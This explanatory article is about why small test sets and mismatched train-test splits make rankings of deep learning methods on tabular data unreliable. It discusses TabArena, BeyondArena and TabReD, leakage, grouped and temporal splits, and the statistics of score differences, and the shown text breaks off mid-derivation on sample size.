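# Why small test sets and non-i.i.d. splits make rankings of deep learning methods on tabular data unreliable

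## What is compared and how a ranking is made

Tabular data has one row for each patient, loan or house and one column for each thing recorded about it. A tabular prediction method learns from rows where one column, the label, is known, and then predicts the label for new rows. The task is classification when the label is a category (repaid or defaulted) and regression when it is a number (a sale price). Much of the data used to make decisions in finance, medicine and industry is tabular. There are dozens of prediction methods for it, and a growing share of them are deep learning methods, which use neural networks with many layers.

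Researchers rank deep learning methods on tabular data by training each one on part of a dataset, scoring its predictions on held-out rows, repeating this on many datasets and combining the scores. Many of the datasets are small, so the chance selection of held-out rows can decide which of two similar methods ranks higher. The held-out rows may also differ systematically from the rows the model would be used on in practice, and then the ranking can be wrong however much data there is.

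### The competing methods

Gradient-boosted trees were the default choice for years. A decision tree sorts rows into groups by yes-or-no questions about single columns (is income above 30,000?) and gives every row in a group the same prediction. Boosting adds up the predictions of many small trees, fitting each new tree to the errors the earlier ones leave. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the standard programs. In *TabFM*, Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues (2026) attribute the success of trees to the way these questions handle mixed column types, missing entries and irregular scales.

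The simplest neural network for tables is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of layers that each multiply their inputs by learned weights and apply a simple nonlinear function. RealMLP is an MLP with carefully chosen default settings. TabM (Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and Babenko, 2024) is a single network that works like a group of MLPs. These MLPs share most of their parameters and train at the same time, and the network makes several predictions for each row.

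TabR and ModernNCA are retrieval-based networks, which use the training rows at prediction time. The network learns to place similar rows close together, and the prediction for a new row uses its neighbours' labels. ModernNCA takes a weighted average of those labels, while TabR passes the neighbours and their labels through further layers.

All of these methods start from scratch on every dataset. A tabular foundation model is instead a single network trained in advance on a large number of tables, which a user then applies to a new table, usually without further training. The network takes the new table's labelled and unlabelled rows together as input and predicts the missing labels in a single pass. TabPFN introduced the approach, and TabICL extended it to larger tables.

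The Neuralk-AI Research Team (2026), in *Seldon TFM family*, gives the theory behind most of these models. Let $\phi$ be a process that could have generated a table, and let the prior $p(\phi)$ be a probability distribution over such processes, which the makers choose. For labelled rows $D$ and a new row $x^*$, the ideal prediction is

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, \phi)\, p(\phi \mid D)\, d\phi.$$

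This integral averages the predictions of all possible processes, weighting each by its probability given $D$. Nobody can compute it for a realistic prior. Instead, the network is trained on synthetic tables drawn from the prior. Some labels are hidden, and training minimises the average of $-\log q(y^* \mid x^*, D)$, where $q$ is the probability the network gives to the hidden label. This pushes $q$ towards the integral. The network works well on a real table only to the extent that the table resembles those drawn from the prior.

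### TabArena and BeyondArena

Much of the current evidence comes from two related benchmarks. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) selected 51 of 1,053 datasets from earlier studies, 38 of them for classification. Each dataset had to have a real prediction task, between 500 and 250,000 training rows, and data that is independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each row is a separate draw from one unchanging population. In practice, the test for i.i.d. data was whether a random split, which assigns rows to training or testing by chance, suits the task. The leaderboard launched with 16 models and was open to new ones. By 16 November 2026 it had 109 entries from 59 models, because the same model can have separate entries for its default, tuned, and tuned and ensembled versions.

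*Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) introduced BeyondArena, a broader benchmark of 142 datasets chosen from 1,128 candidates. The datasets have between 100 and a million training rows, and the benchmark launched with 11 models. A random split suits 103 of the datasets. The other 39 need a temporal split, where the test rows come later than the training rows, or a grouped split, where all rows from one patient or hospital are in either the training set or the test set.

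The people who run these benchmarks also make some of the methods they compare. Among the seven TabArena authors, David Holzmüller co-wrote RealMLP and TabICL, and Lennart Purucker and Frank Hutter co-wrote TabPFNv2. Nick Erickson, Purucker and Prateek Mutalik Desai develop AutoGluon, the automated system TabArena uses as its reference. Four BeyondArena authors, including Purucker, Erickson and Hutter, have ties to Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN.

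Both groups declare these interests and publish their code, and BeyondArena's launch results do not look like favouritism. Foundation models lost to older methods on large and grouped data, and the organisers' choice to drop the column that identifies the group put TabPFN-2.6 at a disadvantage. However, people who know a benchmark from the inside can build models to suit it. Jäger, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *TabPFN-3.5*, tuned their synthetic training tables towards wide tables, grouped data and columns with very many categories, where earlier foundation models had trailed on BeyondArena. This may be a real improvement in the model, but it also makes BeyondArena a less independent test of TabPFN than of its rivals.

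### From one dataset to a place in the ranking

Suppose a dataset has 600 rows, 60 of them positive (the class of interest, say patients who relapsed). The experimenter randomly divides it into three folds of 200 rows, with 20 positives in each. Each fold takes a turn as the test set, which is used only to score the finished model, while the other 400 rows are used for training. This division into test and training rows is called the outer split. With 400 training rows, the dataset is too small for TabArena but within BeyondArena's size range, so the steps below follow the rules of Purucker and colleagues.

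Most methods have settings to choose, such as the number of trees or the learning rate. Choosing them by test score would bias the test results, so the experimenter divides the 400 training rows again, into five parts of 80 rows with 8 positives each. In this inner split, each part serves once as validation data while the method trains on the other 320 rows. For training sets under 500 rows, the rules require repeating this five times with a new division each time, which makes 25 fits per candidate setting. With 25 random settings, one method needs 625 fits on one outer split. Erickson and colleagues, whose inner split has eight parts, tried 200 random settings and the default.

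Tuning selects either the setting with the best validation score or a weighted mixture of several settings, labelled "tuned and ensembled" on the leaderboards. For conventional methods, the final predictor averages the models from the inner folds. The foundation models in BeyondArena are not tuned and take all 400 labelled rows as input.

The finished model scores the 200 test rows, and a metric turns the result into one number. For two classes, both benchmarks use ROC AUC, the share of positive-negative pairs in which the model scores the positive case higher, with ties counting half. Each test fold in the example has 20 positives and 180 negatives, which makes 3,600 pairs. Guessing gives about 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Accuracy would be a poor guide here because a model that labels every row negative is right 90% of the time. Accuracy also depends on the threshold between the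 classes, which is why Purucker and colleagues avoided it.

For tasks with three or more classes, the benchmarks use log-loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the true class. The loss is about 0.11 at $p = 0.9$ and 4.6 at $p = 0.01$, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Expected log-loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. A model can therefore pick the right class most of the time and still score badly because its predictions are overconfident. Purucker and colleagues tested how much this matters by calibrating the models, which means adjusting their probabilities after training. Calibration improved nine of the 11 models and changed the ranking somewhat. Kendall's tau between the original and new rankings was 0.85, where 1 means identical and -1 means reversed.

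For regression, the metric is root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error across rows. Because the errors are squared, a single error of 10 counts as much as a hundred errors of 1.

These numbers do not add up across datasets. An RMSE in dollars and a ROC AUC have no common unit, and 0.9 may be excellent on one dataset and poor on another. One way round this is to average each method's scores over the outer splits, rank the methods within each dataset and then average the ranks. TabArena and BeyondArena mainly use Elo, a rating system from chess. Every outer split of every dataset counts as a match between each pair of methods, with datasets weighted equally, and the ratings $R$ are those that best fit the results under

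$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

A 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 91%, and a 100-point lead means 64%. The zero point is arbitrary. TabArena assigns 1000 points to a default random forest (an older tree method), while BeyondArena assigns 1000 to a default XGBoost, so ratings can't be compared across the two boards.

Elo also ignores the size of a win, so a win by 0.0001 in ROC AUC counts the same as a win by 0.1. Both benchmarks therefore also report improvability, the percentage by which a method's error would fall if it matched the best method. If the best error is 0.10 and a method's error is 0.125, its improvability is 20%.

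### Trees and networks since 2021

Researchers first disputed whether neural networks could match boosted trees on tabular data. Yury Gorishniy and colleagues compared the two in 2021 and found no overall winner. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Amitai Armon, in an article subtitled *Deep Learning Is Not All You Need*, found that XGBoost outperformed several recent networks. By 2022 Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux were investigating why trees still did better, and in 2023 Duncan McElfresh and colleagues studied the conditions under which networks outperform them.

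Much of that evidence is now less convincing. Erickson and colleagues checked the datasets of these four studies against TabArena's criteria. In each of the first two studies, 1 of 11 datasets passed, compared with 12 of 47 in the third and 13 of 196 in the fourth. Some datasets failed for reasons that need not make a comparison unreliable, such as their licence. Others failed because they did not pose a real prediction task or because a random split was inappropriate for them.

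The ranking in TabArena's launch results depended on how much tuning and ensembling each method received. With ordinary tuning, CatBoost came first. When the organisers also ensembled each method's hyperparameter settings, TabM, LightGBM and RealMLP overtook it. TabPFNv2 led by a wide margin on the 33 datasets small enough for it to handle. Erickson and colleagues concluded that the choice between trees and deep learning is a false dichotomy, because an ensemble of all the models beat every individual model.

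By 2026 foundation models had taken the lead on i.i.d. data. That September, Jäger and colleagues, Kong and colleagues, and Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *LimiX-2*, each ranked their own model first on TabArena. All three results can be correct because they compared different sets of models. For example, the table that TabFM leads includes TabPFN-3 but not TabPFN-3.5. The leaders are much further ahead of the older methods than of each other. On the classification datasets, Kong and colleagues rate TabFM at 1769 and a tuned RealMLP, the best conventional single model in their table, at 1437. By the formula above, TabFM should win about 87% of matches between the two.

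Foundation models have a less secure lead outside i.i.d. data. At BeyondArena's launch, they were significantly better than everything else on half of the datasets, level with the best conventional method on another fifth, and clearly behind on 42 datasets. Purucker and colleagues looked for the cause and found only two properties that stood out, grouped splits and more than 100,000 training rows. Temporal data had also seemed to matter, probably because 57% of the temporal datasets are that large, compared with 8% of the rest.

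TabPFN-3.5 has since come first on a reduced version of BeyondArena in its makers' own tests, but tuned and ensembled MLPs kept the lead on grouped, temporal and large data. In some of the grouped tests, Jäger and colleagues let TabPFN use the group identifier that BeyondArena removes, so those results are not fully comparable. Ioannidis (2026) likewise found in *TabBioMed* that foundation models were the strongest family on 94 biomedical datasets, though trees and tuned MLPs often did better when computing time was limited.

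### Variance and bias

Small gaps near the top of these leaderboards can come from chance. In its own run on TabArena's 38 classification datasets, the Neuralk-AI team rated its model Seldon+ at 1947, between LimiX-2 at 1969 and Kumo-Tabular at 1941. The 95% interval for Seldon+ ran from 1858 to 2073. An equally reasonable choice of datasets could easily have ranked the three differently.

The same thing happens inside a single dataset. Call the gap between two methods' scores on the same test rows their paired difference, $d$, and write it as

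$$d = \Delta + b + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap on the rows where the model will actually be used, and $\varepsilon$ is the chance error from which rows happened to be drawn. In the running example, each positive row takes part in 180 of the 3,600 pairs. If method A scores one patient above all the negatives and method B scores the same patient below them all, that patient alone gives A a lead of 0.05 in ROC AUC on that fold. A fresh sample of 600 patients might not include anyone like that. This is variance, because another equally valid draw would give another order. Averaging over more draws reduces it, but splitting the same 600 rows again removes only the part that comes from the splitting.

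The remaining term, $b$, is bias, which arises when the split does not match the intended use. Suppose the 600 patients come from five hospitals and the model is meant for a sixth. A random split puts patients from every hospital on both sides, so a method can raise its score by learning patterns specific to those five hospitals, which do not help in the sixth. The wrong method can rank first if some methods gain more from this than others. Equal gains would make the scores too high but leave $b$ at zero and the ranking unchanged. Using more random splits does not reduce $b$, because it is the same for all of them. Holding out one whole hospital at a time fits the intended use much better, but it leaves only five test sets, so the smaller bias can come with more variance.

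## Choosing a train-test split that matches the intended use

The test rows should resemble the rows the model will be used on, so that the bias $b$ stays small. The table alone does not determine which rows those are. In *Beyond IID*, Purucker and colleagues imagine two fraud analysts, Alice and Bob, who have the same table of transactions but need different splits.

Alice wants to find fraud among past transactions for investigators to follow up. Her labeled transactions and the ones she will score come from the same period, so a random split gives her a fair test. Bob wants to stop fraud as it happens. His model will only score transactions newer than all its training data, so he needs a temporal split.

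Alice and Bob need different splits. With a random split, Bob would train on transactions from the same days as his test rows, and he would overrate any method that benefits from this. With a temporal split, Alice would test her model on a period it had no labels from, which never happens in her work, so she would underrate it.

Alice's transactions are not independent, since a thief may use one stolen card ten times in an afternoon. A random split does not need independence. It only needs the rows to be exchangeable, which means that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged:

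$$P(z_1, z_2, \dots, z_n) = P(z_{\pi(1)}, z_{\pi(2)}, \dots, z_{\pi(n)}) \quad \text{for every reordering } \pi,$$

where $z_i$ is a row together with its label. Cards from a shuffled deck are exchangeable in this sense. Each card changes the odds for the next one, but every order is equally likely. If chance decided which of Alice's past transactions have labels, any labelled row could just as well have been an unlabelled one, so labelled rows held out at random can stand in for the unlabelled ones. The argument breaks down if investigators only labelled transactions that looked suspicious. It also breaks down for Bob if fraud changes over time, because next month's transactions then follow a different pattern from last month's.

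In benchmarks, tasks like Alice's are conventionally called i.i.d., although they require only exchangeability. Bob's non-i.i.d. split is the right one for his task. A grouped split can also be right if it matches the intended use. If a clinic will use a model on people it already treats, the training set should include their earlier visits, because the model will have access to those visits in use. If the model is for new patients, the training set must exclude all visits by test patients. Any split, i.i.d. or not, can bias the ranking if it does not match the intended use.

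Many tables have more than one kind of structure. Splitting a bank's transactions by time still puts some customers in both the training and test sets, and splitting them by customer still mixes old and new transactions. Other structures matter too, and *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (2023) also covers spatial data, rows that entered the sample with unequal probabilities, and labels arranged in a hierarchy.

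### Why a random split favours some methods

Suppose a table has one row per visit, most patients have several visits, and the model is for new patients. A random 3-fold split puts each row in the test fold with probability one third. For a test row from a patient with $m$ visits, the probability that the training set contains at least one other visit by the same patient is about

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{m-1}.$$

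If a random split puts two-thirds of patient visits in the training set, the chance that a test visit's patient also appears there is 67% for patients with two visits and 99% for those with five. If the label is a lasting condition, the training set then contains the answer for most test rows. This is leakage, meaning information in the training data or features that would not be available when the model is used.

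Leakage changes the ranking when methods differ in how much they gain from it. Take two methods and, for simplicity, measure accuracy. Method G relies on general patterns and is right about 80% of new patients. Method M is right about only 70% of new patients, but it recognises a patient it has seen before and copies the label. If a share $q$ of the test rows has a match in the training set, M's accuracy is

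$$q + 0.7\,(1-q),$$

which passes 80% once $q$ exceeds one third. At $q = 0.5$, M scores 85% and ranks first. In the equation $d = \Delta + b + \varepsilon$, with $d$ as M's lead over G, the true gap $\Delta$ is −10 points, the bias $b$ is +15, and M appears to lead by 5.

Retrieval-based networks such as TabR are the obvious candidates for method M, since they predict from the labels of similar training rows. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev et al., 2024) reports real cases in popular tabular benchmarks. The compass dataset, where the task is to predict whether someone will be rearrested after release, seems to contain many duplicate rows, and TabR makes large gains on it. In Gesture Phase, all 9,873 rows come from seven videos of three people. A random split puts moments from the same video in both the training and test sets, so it does not measure performance on a new person or even on a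 new video of the same person. In electricity, where the task is to predict whether the price in an Australian market will rise or fall, TabR can get close to 100% accuracy under a random split.

Rows from neighbouring dates have much the same effect as duplicates. The Bike Sharing Demand dataset has 17,379 rows from 2011 and 2012, and the task is to predict how many bikes are in use from the date and the weather. Under a random split, the training set usually contains the hours just before and just after a test hour, so a model can estimate demand from both sides. A model predicting tomorrow's demand has only earlier data. Trees can also benefit from a random split if some column tracks the date, because they can group rows from a short stretch of time and predict their average. Later data all falls after the last cut on that column, so the tree treats it as part of the final stretch in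 the training data.

Other networks can exploit leaks too. In the eye_movements dataset, rows belong to numbered assignments, and Rubachev and colleagues report that some models can predict the label perfectly from the assignment number. One is MLP-PLR, an MLP that converts each numerical feature into a learned vector before the first layer. Foundation models take the training rows as input when they predict, so they could in principle copy labels from closely matching rows.

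Cutting folds from a sorted file without shuffling causes a different kind of mismatch. If the file for the same 600 patients, 60 of whom relapsed, lists the relapses first, the first fold of 200 rows gets all 60 positives and the other two folds get none. When the first fold is the test set, the models train on 400 negatives and no positives. When either of the other folds is the test set, ROC AUC is undefined because there are no positive-negative pairs.

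The damage is harder to see when a file is sorted by hospital. With five hospitals of 120 patients each, the first of three folds contains all of hospital 1 and 80 patients from hospital 2, whose other 40 patients are in the training set, so the split is neither random nor grouped by hospital. Row order can also directly reveal labels to a method that can use a row's position. Purucker and colleagues therefore shuffle the rows of every i.i.d. and grouped dataset, and sort only the temporal datasets, by date.

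### Leaks and drift in existing benchmarks

In the published version of *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2025) report their full audit of 100 classification and regression datasets from earlier work. These include the benchmarks of Grinsztajn and colleagues and of McElfresh and colleagues, which shaped the early debate about tree-based models and neural networks. They found leaks in 11 of the datasets. They also judged 25 not to be inherently tabular, for example because their columns are image pixels, and 13 to be synthetic or of unknown origin.

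Judging by the notes on each dataset, eight of the 11 leaks involve splitting related rows at random, as in the cases above. The other three come from the columns or the label, and no split can repair them:

- In sulfur, the original data had two closely related gas concentrations to predict. The benchmark version uses one of them as a feature for predicting the other.
- In SGEMM GPU kernel performance, the task is to predict how long a matrix multiplication takes. Three of the four original target variables are among the features, and once they are included, a random forest gives all the other columns zero importance.
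- In visualizing_soil, a technical variable replaced soil resistivity as the label. A simple rule based on two other columns does as well as the best published model.

Excluding the datasets with such defects, Rubachev and colleagues counted 53 that might drift because their rows come from different times. Only 15 of them have the timestamps that a temporal split requires. In the benchmark by Grinsztajn and colleagues, 22 datasets needed a temporal split by this standard and five had timestamps. In the one by McElfresh and colleagues, 12 needed one and none had timestamps. None of the earlier benchmarks in the audit used temporal splits, even where timestamps were available.

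The figure of 53 probably overstates the number of datasets where a random split misleads. It includes audiology records from 1987, a table of sick horses from 1989 and two old sets of credit applications, all of which BeyondArena later accepted as i.i.d. tasks. Rubachev and colleagues flag data that accumulated over time, while Purucker and colleagues ask whether the application imposes a particular structure on the test rows. The tables have no dates, so nobody can measure how much these datasets drift.

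### What happens to the ranking when the split changes

The most direct way to measure the effect of a split is to change only the split and keep the data and methods fixed. TabReD allows this for temporal splits because its eight industrial datasets have timestamps. They cover subjects such as Moscow house prices, loan defaults, delivery times and the weather. For each dataset, Rubachev and colleagues made three temporal splits by sliding a window along the data, and three random splits with the same numbers of training, validation and test rows. They ran a plain MLP, MLP-PLR, XGBoost and TabR on all of them and averaged the results over the three splits of each type and 15 random seeds.

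Rubachev and colleagues report that XGBoost's margin over the MLPs was smaller on the temporal tests than on the random ones, and they name six of the eight datasets as showing this. They cautiously suggest that trees may cope less well with change over time, or may have been exploiting leakage in the random splits. The temporal scores also generally varied more from seed to seed.

The 2025 version includes more methods and gives each one's average improvement over the plain MLP. It also has a third condition, which keeps the temporal split but cuts each dataset to its 20 most important columns.

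| Method | Random split | Temporal split | Temporal split, 20 columns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XGBoost | 2.02% | 0.91% | 0.97% |
| Ensemble of MLP-PLRs | 0.96% | 1.28% | 0.98% |
| TabR | 0.60% | −2.78% | 1.09% |
| MLP-PLR | 0.47% | 0.61% | 0.69% |
| Ensemble of MLPs | 0.28% | 0.67% | 0.52% |
| MLP trained with augmentation and reconstruction | −0.47% | −1.98% | −0.13% |

XGBoost leads by a clear margin on random splits, but the ensemble of MLP-PLRs leads on temporal splits. If the plain MLP counts as a seventh method at 0%, Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.43, and six of the 21 pairs of methods switch order. Four of those six pairs include TabR, which falls from third place to last.

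TabR's fall is weaker evidence about the effect of time than it appears. Rubachev and colleagues attribute its better result on random splits mostly to a single dataset, Weather. The last column of the table also shows that TabR does well on temporal splits when the datasets have only 20 features. The full datasets have about 100 to 1,000 features, many of them noisy or correlated, which may lead TabR to choose poor neighbours. XGBoost's change is smaller but more consistent across datasets.

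The experiment also changed two things at once, because its random splits chose the validation rows at random as well as the test rows. In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) kept the later test rows and changed only the validation split from temporal to random. This improved the scores, most of all for retrieval-based methods. Part of TabR's poor results may therefore come from how Rubachev and colleagues selected its settings.

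Another limit is that the comparison used only three windows per dataset, which give little information about how much the results depend on which rows ended up in the test set. The 15 seeds measure only random variation in training. The eight datasets are large and industrial, with none from medicine or the social sciences, and the comparison did not include foundation models. It is good evidence that a temporal split can change how trees and networks rank on similar data, but it does not show how large the effect typically is on tabular data in general.

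Raw scores are harder to interpret than the gaps between methods, because later rows can be easier or harder to predict for reasons unrelated to leakage. On the loan default data, errors fell as the test rows got later. Rubachev and colleagues explain that labels can become less noisy over time, which improves the scores even though the shift still makes the model perform worse than one trained on data from the later period.

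For grouped data, Purucker and colleagues ran the equivalent test on two datasets, replacing the grouped outer split with a random one. They used six models: a linear model, ExtraTrees, LightGBM, RealMLP, TabPFN-2.6 and TabICLv2. In the first dataset, musk, each row is one shape that a molecule can take, so one molecule has many rows. Under the random split, almost every model had an error of about zero, and Kendall's tau between the model rankings under the grouped and random splits was 0.60. The second dataset, sat11_hand_algo_runtime, contains the running times of programs that solve logic problems. The random split made this task much easier but not trivial, and tau was 0.49.

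If there are no ties, a tau of 0.60 means that one pair of methods in five changes order, and 0.49 means about one in four. On musk, the random split left differences too small to matter, so the ranking has little meaning, and the main harm is that the test no longer separates good models from bad ones. The other dataset is better evidence that a random split can reorder methods that still differ. Purucker and colleagues chose these two datasets as examples, so the results show that large distortions happen but not how common they are.

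### When every dataset has its proper split

Swapping the split shows what the wrong choice does to a dataset. A separate question is whether temporal and grouped data favour different methods when every dataset has the right split. This matters for anyone deciding which datasets a benchmark should include. Purucker and colleagues singled out grouped and very large data as the weak points of foundation models by fitting a linear regression to BeyondArena's datasets:

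$$r_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{i1} + \dots + \beta_8 x_{i8} + e_i.$$

Here $r_i$ is the rank of the best foundation model on dataset $i$ among 28 entries, averaged over the outer splits, where a higher number is worse. Each $x$ is 1 if the dataset has a given property and 0 otherwise. The properties are temporal splits, grouped splits, three size classes, many columns, text, and categorical columns with many values. Each coefficient $\beta$ estimates how many places the best foundation model drops when a dataset has that property and its other properties stay the same.

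In the regression, the best foundation model ranked 8.0 places lower on datasets with more than 100,000 training rows (95% interval 4.7 to 11.3) and 5.9 places lower on those with grouped splits (3.2 to 8.7). It ranked only 0.2 places lower on datasets with temporal splits (−2.8 to 3.1), compared with 3.8 places lower when the regression left out size and the other properties. Grouped datasets do not tend to be larger than others, and the effect of grouped splits was almost as large (5.6 places) among the 120 datasets with at most 100,000 rows.

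This result is compatible with TabReD, where time clearly mattered, because the two studies measure different things. TabReD compared trees, MLPs and retrieval-based networks on the same data under different splits. The regression compares foundation models with all their rivals, across datasets that each have one split. If a temporal split hurts foundation models and their best rivals about equally, the foundation models' rank will not change. All the temporal datasets in the regression also had temporal splits, so the result is no evidence that random splits would be safe for those datasets.

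The regression does not rule out a moderate effect of time either. Only about nine of BeyondArena's 21 temporal datasets have 100,000 rows or fewer, which leaves little data for separating the effect of time from the effect of size, and the interval still allows a shift of about three places in either direction. The evidence on groups is firmer for foundation models as a family than for particular methods, since only about 5% of the pairs of methods differ significantly on the 18 grouped datasets.

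### Building each kind of split

Choosing a split starts with describing which rows the model will score, what people will know about those rows when it scores them, and how long the model will run before someone retrains it. The split should then reproduce these conditions as closely as the data allows.

In a temporal split, the test period is as long as the time until the model is retrained. Suppose a bank has three years of data, from January 2023 to December 2025, and retrains its model every quarter. The first split uses October to December 2025 for testing and all earlier data for training. Each further split moves the test period back one quarter and again trains on all the data before it. Purucker and colleagues build their temporal splits this way and stop when the training set would contain less than half of the original data. If the rows are spread evenly over time, the bank gets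 six splits, the oldest of which trains on the first 18 months. The most recent split has the most training data and is closest to how the bank will use the model.

Labels often arrive late, and the split has to allow for this. If it takes six months to find out whether a borrower has defaulted, a model trained on 1 October cannot learn from the outcomes of loans made in August. Those loans have to stay out of the training set, even though the finished table contains their labels.

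The features need the same check. A column is safe if its value would be known at the time of prediction. A model trained in September can use the amount of a November transaction to judge that transaction. But a model that judges loan applications cannot use the number of missed payments on the loan, because nobody knows it on the day of the application. Leaks are easy to overlook in summary columns, such as a customer's average spending when it includes months after the prediction. Purucker and colleagues checked every feature of their temporal datasets in this way and removed columns and rows where necessary.

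For a grouped split, the key should be the largest unit that will be new when the model is in use. With the 600 patients from five hospitals, the key should be the patient if the model is for new patients at the same hospitals, and the hospital if it is for a sixth hospital. Splitting by hospital also keeps each patient on one side of the split, as long as nobody attended two of the hospitals. If the model is for a sixth hospital, splitting by patient would leave most of the bias in place. Using the larger unit reduces the effective sample size, which is the number of independent patients who would carry as much information.

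Researchers must also decide what to do with the column that identifies the group. A model may learn to rely on a hospital's code number, which doesn't help it make predictions for hospitals outside the training data. Purucker and colleagues drop the column when each row has its own label. When all rows in a group share a label, they replace the column with summaries of those rows, such as means and maximums, because all the rows are available at prediction time.

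They then tested seven models without the group preprocessing. Kendall's tau between the rankings with and without it was 0.81 for tasks with shared labels and only 0.43 for tasks with a label per row. Most models did better with the preprocessing, but TabPFN-2.6 was the clear exception. A ranking on grouped data can therefore depend on the preprocessing about as much as on the split, so experimenters should report whether they used it.

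For a random split, the experimenter should shuffle the rows and, for classification, stratify them so that each fold has about the same share of every class. The experimenter should also look for duplicates. Exact copies are easy to find by comparing rows, but near-copies take more work. One way to find them is to match each test row with its closest training row and inspect the unusually close pairs. Copies created by an error in data preparation should be deleted, and repeated records of the same thing should share a group key. Some identical rows are harmless, because different people can have the same age, income and postcode, and such matches will also occur in use.

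Some leaks come from columns unrelated to time or groups, and these can remain however the data is split. Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality*, found three more datasets in the benchmark by Grinsztajn and colleagues where a feature reveals the label. The leaks had inflated the scores of LightGBM, XGBoost, an MLP and TabM, and removing the leaking columns often changed how the models ranked. OpenML, the repository that supplied the data, lets uploaders mark columns that models should ignore, but for many datasets this information is missing or incomplete.

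Published data can also contain leaks that nobody can undo. Principal component analysis, for example, replaces the original columns with combinations of them. If someone applied it to the whole table before publishing, the values in the training rows already depend on the test rows. Purucker and colleagues reject such datasets.

Tschalzev and colleagues recommend investigating any dataset where all models score close to perfect on an intuitive metric such as ROC AUC. This check would flag musk under a random split but miss sat11_hand_algo_runtime, where the scores improved without becoming perfect. If the table has a date or a group key, a better check is to run a few fast methods under both the random split and the stricter one, including at least one that can copy labels from similar rows, such as a nearest-neighbour model. If that model gains far more from the random split than the others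 do, the rows are related in a way that affects the ranking. The experimenter then has to decide whether those relations will also exist when the model is used.

Many older tables, like most of the 53 datasets that Rubachev and colleagues flagged for possible drift, have neither dates nor group keys, so they can't be split by time or group. Benchmark designers can leave such datasets out, or keep the random split and claim only that the ranking holds for new rows from the same period and sources.

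## How much a small or unbalanced test set can show

Matching the split to the intended use keeps the bias $b$ small but does not reduce the chance error $\varepsilon$. On small datasets, this error is often larger than the true gap between two good methods, and small datasets are common. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) found that, among the most popular fifth of OpenML datasets, most have under 1,000 rows. With three folds, each test set from such a dataset has at most 333 rows.

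Chance affects a score in two ways. Other test rows would have given the same trained model a different score, and other training rows or another random seed would have produced a different model. Eve and colleagues write the total variance of a test score $R$ as

$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = \mathbb{E}_g\big[\operatorname{Var}(R \mid g)\big] + \operatorname{Var}_g\big(R^*(g)\big),$$

where $g$ is the trained model and $R^*(g)$ is the score it would get on an unlimited number of test rows. The first term shrinks as the test set grows, and simple formulas give its size. The second term is there however large the test set is, and measuring it means training the method again.

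### The error in a single accuracy score

Suppose a model is right on a new row with probability $p$. Score each test row 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. The mean of this score is $p$, and because $1^2 = 1$ and $0^2 = 0$, the mean of its square is also $p$. Its variance is therefore $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$. Accuracy is the average over $m$ test rows, and if the rows are independent, averaging divides the variance by $m$. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is the square root:

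$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}.$$

About 95% of test scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the model's true accuracy. If that accuracy is 85%, the margin is 7 percentage points with 100 test rows, 4.9 with 200, 2.2 with 1,000 and 0.7 with 10,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many rows.

Real errors are often larger than the formula predicts. In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) calculated a margin of about 7 points for 100 brain scans, but cross-validated accuracies on real scans were typically off by around 10. The formula leaves out variation from training and assumes independent observations, which brain scans often are not. Varoquaux also looked at a public competition to diagnose schizophrenia, which scored every entry on two test sets, one of 30 people and one of 28. An entry's two accuracies commonly differed by up to about 15 points in either direction.

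### The gap between two methods on the same rows

When two methods are tested on the same rows, the uncertainty in their comparison depends on the variance of the paired difference between their scores, so the margin of error of a single score is a poor guide. If the sample happens to contain many patients whose outcomes are hard to predict, both scores fall and the gap between them may barely change.

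Let $s_A$ be the share of rows that only method A gets right, and $s_B$ the share that only method B gets right. On each row, A's score minus B's is 1 with probability $s_A$, −1 with probability $s_B$ and otherwise 0. The mean of this difference is $s_A - s_B$ and the mean of its square is $s_A + s_B$, so over $m$ independent rows the accuracy gap has variance

$$\frac{s_A + s_B - (s_A - s_B)^2}{m}.$$

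The accuracy gap between two methods depends only on the test rows that one method gets right and the other gets wrong. Two methods with 85% accuracy and unrelated errors would disagree in this way on about 25% of rows. With 200 test rows, the standard error of the gap would then be 3.6 percentage points. If they disagree on only 10% of rows, the standard error is 2.2 points.

This much disagreement is realistic. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that the variance of the paired difference on one question is usually close to $p(1-p)$. At 85% accuracy, that means disagreement on about 13% of questions. Part of this disagreement comes from language models giving different answers to the same question on different runs, which a trained tabular model usually does not do. Anyone who has saved the predictions of two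 tabular methods can count the rows on which they disagree.

Suppose A's true accuracy is 85.5%, B's is 84.5%, and they disagree on 10% of rows, so $s_A = 0.055$ and $s_B = 0.045$. In a test set of 200 rows, about 20 rows determine which method scores higher, and A is right on 11 of them on average. B can score higher by chance if it is right on a few more of these rows than expected.

| Test rows | Standard error of the gap | Chance that the worse method ranks first |
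| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 2.2 points | 33% |
| 500 | 1.4 points | 24% |
| 2,000 | 0.7 points | 8% |
| 7,800 | 0.4 points | 0.3% |

These chances use the normal approximation and divide ties evenly between the methods.

### How many rows a comparison needs

Ranking the better method first is a weaker result than showing that the gap is unlikely to be chance. By the usual standard, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The measured gap varies too, so the true gap must be larger than that for the test to succeed reliably. For an 80% chance of success, called 80% power, it must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting the true gap $\delta$ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for $m$ gives

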